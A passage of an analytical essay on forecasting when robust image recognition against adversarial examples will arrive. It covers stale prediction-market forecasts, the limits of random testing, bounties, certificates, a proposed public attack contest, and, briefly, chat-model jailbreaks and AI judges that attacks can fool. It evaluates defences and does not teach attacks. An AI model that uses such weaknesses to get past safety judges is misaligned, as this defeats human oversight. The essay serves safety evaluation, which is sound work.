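| August 2024 to September 2026 | 18% |
| September 2026 to July 2029 | 22% |
| July 2029 to December 2030 | 24% |

The curve implies that a solution is about four times as likely in each coming year as it was in each of the first five. Someone might believe this because AI is advancing quickly. Someone who saw no reason for the increase and kept the early rate of 5% a year would put the chance of a date after 2030 at about 80%, instead of 34%. The rescaled forecast is a starting point, and most of the important disagreement is about this yearly rate.

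### Forecasts that nobody revised

On 31 August 2025, the lower quartile of the community prediction was 18 August 2024. This implied a 25% chance that image recognition had become robust before that date, even though the question was still open more than a year later.

A forecaster who knows that something has not happened gives no probability to past dates. If the community curve were a plain average of individual curves, at least a quarter of the forecasts would have to be out of date to produce this quartile. A quarter would be enough only if those forecasts put all their probability before August 2024. If they put half of it there, half of the forecasts would have to be out of date. Some users may have thought that a solution already existed and Metaculus had not yet recognised it, but this is unlikely to explain a full quarter of the probability.

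Most users had probably made a forecast years before and never returned to it, which would also explain why so little changed between copies. In the 252 days between the December 2024 and August 2025 copies, the median advanced by only 27 days and the number of forecasters rose by one. By October, the number had risen by one more and the median had moved back by 19 days.

The median of September 2026 was therefore misleading even when it was new. If probability is spread evenly between each quartile and the median, about 37% of the August 2025 curve lay before the date of the copy. Removing that share and rescaling the rest moves the median to about November 2028, more than two years after the displayed date.

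Questions with many active users seem less prone to outdated forecasts. In a Metaculus list from 20 June 2026, a question about the first "weakly general" AI system had about 1,700 forecasters and a lower quartile of 11 November 2026, almost five months ahead. Another question, about an AI model's IQ score, had 12 forecasters and a lower quartile of 26 May 2026, almost four weeks in the past. Two questions do not establish a rule, but readers can easily check whether a quartile is in the past, and if it is, they should rescale the forecast before using it.

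## What evidence would show that the problem is solved

A long run of correct answers on a test set is weak evidence about what an attacker can do, so a forecaster updating an old prediction should give it little weight.

### Random tests and attackers who search

Suppose that a classifier labels 10,000 randomly chosen photographs without a single mistake. If its true error rate on such photographs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

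p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the random error rate is below about 0.03%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At an error rate of 0.03%, a service that labels a billion images a day would make 300,000 mistakes daily.

Language models have the same problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may behave safely in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than only counting failures. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk at volumes far larger than the test.

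An image tester could use the gap between a classifier's scores for the right and wrong labels to estimate how many photographs it would take to find a mistake. In an invented example, the smallest gap is 6 among 100 photographs, 5 among 1,000 and 4 among 10,000. If the gap keeps falling by one for every tenfold increase, the first mistake should appear at around 100 million photographs.

Both calculations assume that later images come from the same source as the test images. An attacker's images don't, so the error rate on them can be far higher. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment from *Adversarial Spheres* in which the two classes were points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million random ones, but its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong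 length.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Such a network assigns a point to the inner sphere if

x₁²/a₁² + … + xₙ²/aₙ² < 1

where a₁ to aₙ are the distances from the centre to the boundary along each axis. To be right everywhere, the network needs all of these distances to lie between 1 and 1.3. Suppose that there are 500 dimensions, that a₁ is 0.9 and that all the others are 1.15. A random point on the inner sphere has a little of its length in every direction, so the sum is about 0.76 and the network answers correctly. The point (1, 0, …, 0) is also on the inner sphere, but its sum is 1/0.81, or about 1.23, so the network gives the wrong answer. The chance that a random point lies close enough to the first axis to cause this error is less than one in 10⁷⁵. An attacker who can read the weights finds the error at once.

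### Five kinds of evidence

The value of a test therefore depends mainly on who looks for failures and how hard they try. The table lists five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What a pass supports | How a classifier can pass while the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| A score against fixed attacks | The classifier resists these particular programs | The designers have fitted it to the attacks, or it hides its gradients |
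| The designers' own adaptive attack | The designers could not break it | They lack the skill, or they stop too early |
| An independent adaptive attack | Skilled outsiders with full access could not break it in the time they spent | They run out of time, or the attack needs a new idea |
| A long public bounty on open weights | Many people had a reason to break it and failed | The prize is too small, or the best attackers stay away |
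| A certificate | No attack can ever succeed within a stated set of images | Other recognisable images lie outside the set |

Certificates rank last only as evidence about the unrestricted problem. A correct proof is better evidence than any bounty for the images it covers. But attackers in the unrestricted problem can use any recognisable picture, and no existing certificate covers more than a small fraction of these, so a well-funded bounty is currently better evidence.

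Scores against fixed attacks are even weaker evidence when the designers trained the defence on the same attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues say researchers develop most defences this way. An adaptive attack by the designers is a better test, but they have little reason to keep trying once it fails, because a successful attack would undermine their own paper. All 13 defences that Tramèr and others broke in 2020 had already withstood their designers' adaptive attacks.

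Several failed attacks by outsiders are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose each of three teams has a 70% chance of breaking a weak defence. If their results were independent, the defence would have only a 2.7% chance of surviving all three. But if the teams all rely on the same published techniques, a defence that resists one will probably resist the others, and its chance of surviving all three could be close to 30%.

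People can come to trust a system without a proof that it is secure. Nobody has proved that the encryption standard AES is secure, but cryptographers trust it because many skilled people have attacked it in public and found no practical way in. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Nicholas Carlini compared AES with defences against adversarial examples. He called AES "basically perfect" after less than six years, whereas after more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

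### What an unbroken bounty shows

A bounty produces evidence only if good attackers work on it. Leaving reputation aside, a team has a reason to join if

q · A > c

where A is the prize, q is the team's chance of winning it and c is the cost of the work. If an attack takes an expert ten weeks at $5,000 a week, and the team has a 25% chance of winning, the prize has to exceed $200,000. AI agents that do part of the work would lower this figure.

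Other rules also affect q. The 2018 contest proposal by Brown and colleagues would have split the attackers' prize among all teams that broke a defence in the same week, so a team that expected competition would have had less reason to start. Attackers also needed either an email address linked to a published preprint or permission from the review board, which might have discouraged some capable people outside research.

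Let h be the total number of weeks that skilled attackers spend on a defence, and let m be the average number they need to break a weak one. If they are equally likely to succeed in any week, a weak defence survives with probability e^(−h/m). A forecaster who starts with a probability p that the defence is truly robust should end with

p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−h/m))

The next table starts from p = 10%. In the middle column, all weak defences take an average of ten weeks to break. In the last column, half of them average ten weeks and the other half average 200 weeks.

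| Weeks of skilled work without a break | Chance of true robustness if all weak defences are easy to break | Chance if half of them are hard to break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 23% | 14% |
| 30 | 69% | 20% |
| 60 | 98% | 23% |

In the last column, 60 weeks of failed attacks rule out most of the weak defences that are easy to break but few of those that are hard to break. A forecaster can't observe m directly, so high confidence requires either many more weeks of failed attacks or a reason to think that hard-to-break weak defences are rare. Some defences that were eventually broken, such as diffusion purification, lasted for years.

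The length of the bounty matters only because it gives attackers time to work. Ten teams working full-time for 90 days put in about 129 team-weeks, while a two-year bounty that nobody works on provides no evidence. Organisers should therefore publish how many people took part, and for how long, along with the result.

### What a certificate could assert

For the bird-or-bicycle task, the ideal theorem would be

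for every image x: if H(x) = bird, then f(x) ≠ bicycle

together with the same statement for bicycles. Mathematicians cannot prove this as it stands, because H(x) has no formula.

A designer could replace H with a set of images that a program can describe. For example, the set might contain every picture that a graphics program can produce from 5,000 digital bird models, in any pose and lighting. In principle, a proof could then show that the classifier never labels any of these pictures "bicycle". An attacker could still submit a picture of a bird that resembles none of the models, which the proof would not cover.

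The claim that people would recognise every picture in the set as a bird also needs evidence. Researchers could show a panel 10,000 random pictures from the set. Even if the panel recognised a bird in every one, 0.03% of the set could still be exceptions, and a search might find them easily. A theorem about the classifier would therefore still depend on a sample of human answers.

It is much easier to prove that a classifier abstains. For example, a program could store a million photographs labelled by people, give the stored label to any image within a very small distance of a stored photograph, and abstain on everything else. As long as people's labels don't change over that distance, the program would make no confident mistakes. But it would be useless, because almost every new photograph would be too far from the stored ones to get a label. A certificate is therefore useful only if the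 classifier also has high coverage on new photographs.

In his 2022 slides, Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most, but that work covered only small changes to a given photograph.

### Grades of "solved"

Two people can disagree about whether the problem is solved because they have different problems in mind. The first choice is the task:

| Task | What makes it harder or easier |
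|---|---|
| Two plain classes | There are only two possible confusions, and judges find the pictures easy |
| A thousand classes | There are 999,000 possible confusions, and many classes need expert judges |
| Physical scenes | Objects may be distant or partly hidden, and a camera supplies a constant stream of images |

Even rare errors add up in physical scenes. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a random error rate of 0.03% would mean about 11 wrong labels an hour without any attacker.

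Today's benchmarks are not necessarily easier than the other tasks. Bartoldson and colleagues worry about the lack of a strong defence for a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10, because it suggests that making large general-purpose models robust "may be impractical or even impossible". But CIFAR-10 has tiny images and ten classes, and its standard test does not let the classifier abstain. Somebody could solve the bird-or-bicycle task first, since its pictures are large and clear and the classifier may abstain on difficult ones.

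The second choice is how good the classifier has to be. A unanimous panel is right by definition, but one tired person working alone will sometimes make mistakes, and a buyer might accept a classifier that makes no more than this person does. Under attack, however, their error rates are hard to compare fairly, because the attacker submits only images that the classifier gets wrong, and nobody has searched for images that fool the person. Measuring how many hours a skilled attacker needs to find one image that the classifier confidently gets wrong would be more informative.

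Carlini has proposed a standard for chat models that falls between human-level and error-free performance. It appears in *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, a question on a play-money prediction market about jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a chat model do something it was not supposed to do. A model "reliably withstands" attack if it has been available for a while, no research paper shows how to break it, and people generally agree that it is hard to break. Carlini says most modern software, including Linux, Chrome and Word, reliably withstands attacks today.

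For image classifiers, this standard would allow a rare failure that takes great effort to find. It has two weaknesses. First, a lack of research papers may only mean that nobody has tried. Second, a programmer who fixes a flaw in a browser can usually close that route for good, while Dunn and colleagues' classifier was still easy to fool after 30 rounds of retraining on adversarial images.

The third choice is how much access the attacker has. If nobody has fooled a company's online service, that may be because the service limits queries or blocks suspicious users. These measures can be enough for a customer who only uses the service, but they would not protect the classifier if its weights leaked.

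A claim that the problem is solved should specify the required accuracy, the task, and the attacker's access to the model. The 2018 contest required an error-free classifier with two classes and a white-box attacker. A maker of self-driving cars might want human-level performance on physical scenes against attackers with only black-box access. Meeting one of these standards would not show that a classifier meets the other.

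### Earlier forecasts as a check on judgement

Past forecasts of AI progress show how far wrong such judgements can be, and in which direction. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best results on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. These were their central forecasts for June 2022:

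| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only one of the four benchmarks where progress fell short of the forecast. The shortfall was small, and the result was within the forecasters' 90% range. No published model passed 70.4% until 2023. One benchmark in one year is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that robustness will improve as fast as other abilities.

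Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviewed the next set of results for MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had again been much too low on MMLU, and the true score fell far outside their predicted range. Both results fell comfortably within the ranges Steinhardt himself had predicted. He thinks practice helps, because most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% range needs to be.

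In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) found the same weakness in a larger set of about 30 questions. Readers gave a probability for half of them and, for the other half, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could tell that readers' ranges were too narrow before the outcomes were known. If readers had judged their uncertainty well, about 90% of their ranges would contain the true answer, on average over many questions. But on the programming question, no possible answer lay inside more than half of the ranges. A range of "0 to 100" was certain to contain the answer, but few people were that cautious. Carlini reports that enthusiasts and sceptics alike were overconfident on all the questions.

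The respondents were readers of one website, and many may have answered quickly. Even so, a forecaster who feels 90% sure that robust classifiers will arrive between 2028 and 2035 should probably widen the range in both directions and allow for the possibility that they never arrive.

### A question that could be resolved

Carlini complains that people make claims about AI that are too vague to refute, such as that it can never reason. "Image recognition will become robust" is also too vague to refute until someone specifies a test.

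Even carefully written forecasting questions sometimes have to be annulled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions. An expert also checked 100 questions written by the paper's own AI system, and three needed annulling because the necessary data did not exist. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the named sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. A question that depends on a contest has the same weakness if nobody runs the contest.

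The wording can also leave out an important condition. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether a score of 84.3% on MATH should count, because the model had been able to run code. One reader found nothing against running code in the text of a Metaculus question, while another pointed to a restriction in a comment from 2022.

A better question about image recognition might be: "Will an image classifier survive a public attack on these terms before 1 January 2032?"

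| Term | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Task | The classifier answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The 2018 labelling rule applies, and the gaps in a bicycle's frame and wheels count towards its size. |
| Coverage | The organisers take 10,000 new photographs after the designers submit the classifier. It labels at least 80% correctly and none wrongly. |
| Access | Anyone can download the weights and the code for training and running the classifier. |
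| Attacks | Attackers may submit any image, up to ten per team per day. The organisers run each image 100 times, and one wrong label is enough. |
| Judges | Three people screen each image that causes a wrong label, and another 100 then judge it. All 103 must agree and be certain. Contestants and AI systems may not judge. |
| Prize | The organisers set aside at least $200,000 in advance for the first valid break. |
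| Duration | The attack lasts 12 months. At least five outside teams take part and together record at least 100 weeks of skilled work. |
| Yes | At least one classifier meets all the terms and nobody breaks it. |
| No | At least one such contest takes place, and attackers break every classifier that qualifies. |
| Annulled | Neither outcome occurs before the deadline. |

The large panel protects the defender from borderline pictures that pass by luck. If nine people in ten would be certain that a picture shows a bird, that picture has about a 0.002% chance of satisfying all 103 judges. A team that submitted ten such pictures a day for a year would have about a 7% chance of getting one through. The panel also rejects some clear pictures. If each judge makes a mistake once in 200 answers, a clear picture passes only about 60% of the time, but the attacker can submit another.

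AI judges would be cheaper than human ones, but Rando and colleagues describe two risks in tests of language models, where an AI system often decides whether an answer is harmful. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge. A designer can also build the same judge into the defence, and the two would then agree even when both are wrong.

Annulling the question if no contest takes place gives no credit to forecasters who correctly expected that. A second question, on whether anyone will complete a contest on these terms before the deadline, can fix this. Alternatively, if there is no contest, a panel of experts could decide the original question from the published evidence. That would nearly always produce an answer, but forecasters would have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the state of the technology.

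### A solution and its recognition

A forecast about a public test combines the chance that a solution exists with the chance that somebody tests it and announces the result. Suppose that a forecaster makes these assumptions about the period before the deadline:

- There is a 20% chance that somebody builds a classifier that makes no confident mistakes.
- If so, there is a 50% chance that it enters a suitable contest, and a 90% chance that it then passes every test.
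- If no such classifier exists, there is a 15% chance of a contest and a 5% chance that a weak entry survives it.

The chance of an announced success is then

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.096

or about 10%, half the chance of a real solution. If the deadline passes with no announced success, the forecaster should lower the probability that a solution exists from 20% to about 12%, but not to zero. The 2018 contest is a warning that the testing step can fail for reasons unrelated to the technology.

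The two chances also affect each other. A team with an excellent classifier has a reason to raise money for a contest, so contests are more likely when success is likely. The share of contests that end in success may therefore be higher than the chance that a solution exists. But a company might also build a robust classifier and keep its weights secret, and then outsiders could not run a white-box test.

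The old forecast on Metaculus may also mix the two chances, but nobody can separate them without knowing the resolution conditions.

### Signs that should move a forecast

A new result should change a forecast only if it is more likely in a world where a solution is near than in one where it is not. A rise of one or two points on a leaderboard can happen in either world. These developments would be better reasons to raise the probability of a technical solution:

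- Independent attackers confirm a robust accuracy close to 90%, the estimated human level, on the standard CIFAR-10 test.
- A classifier does well under the most damaging of many attacks that it did not meet in training. In the 2023 results of Kaufmann and colleagues, the best figure of this kind was 14.2%.
- A defence remains unbroken after experts and capable AI agents have spent hundreds of weeks on it, with a large prize available.
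- Someone finds a training method that works against new attacks without needing a list of permitted changes.
- Outsiders with access to the weights of a leading multimodal model fail to find confident mistakes on a simple task.

Other developments should lower it:

- New defences continue to fall to the first serious attack by outsiders.
- Images computed on small open models continue to fool the newest commercial models, as they did in August 2026.
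- Robust accuracy stays level for several more years despite larger networks and more data.
- Skilled researchers leave the problem. Rando and colleagues describe a shift towards language models, and warn that if researchers can't make progress on carefully defined problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

Some news affects only the chance of an official announcement. If a sponsor funds a contest, appoints judges and sets a starting date, a declared result should become much more likely, even if classifiers have not improved. A company's claim of success should hardly change the forecast for the draft question if the company publishes neither the model's weights nor a way for outsiders to test it.
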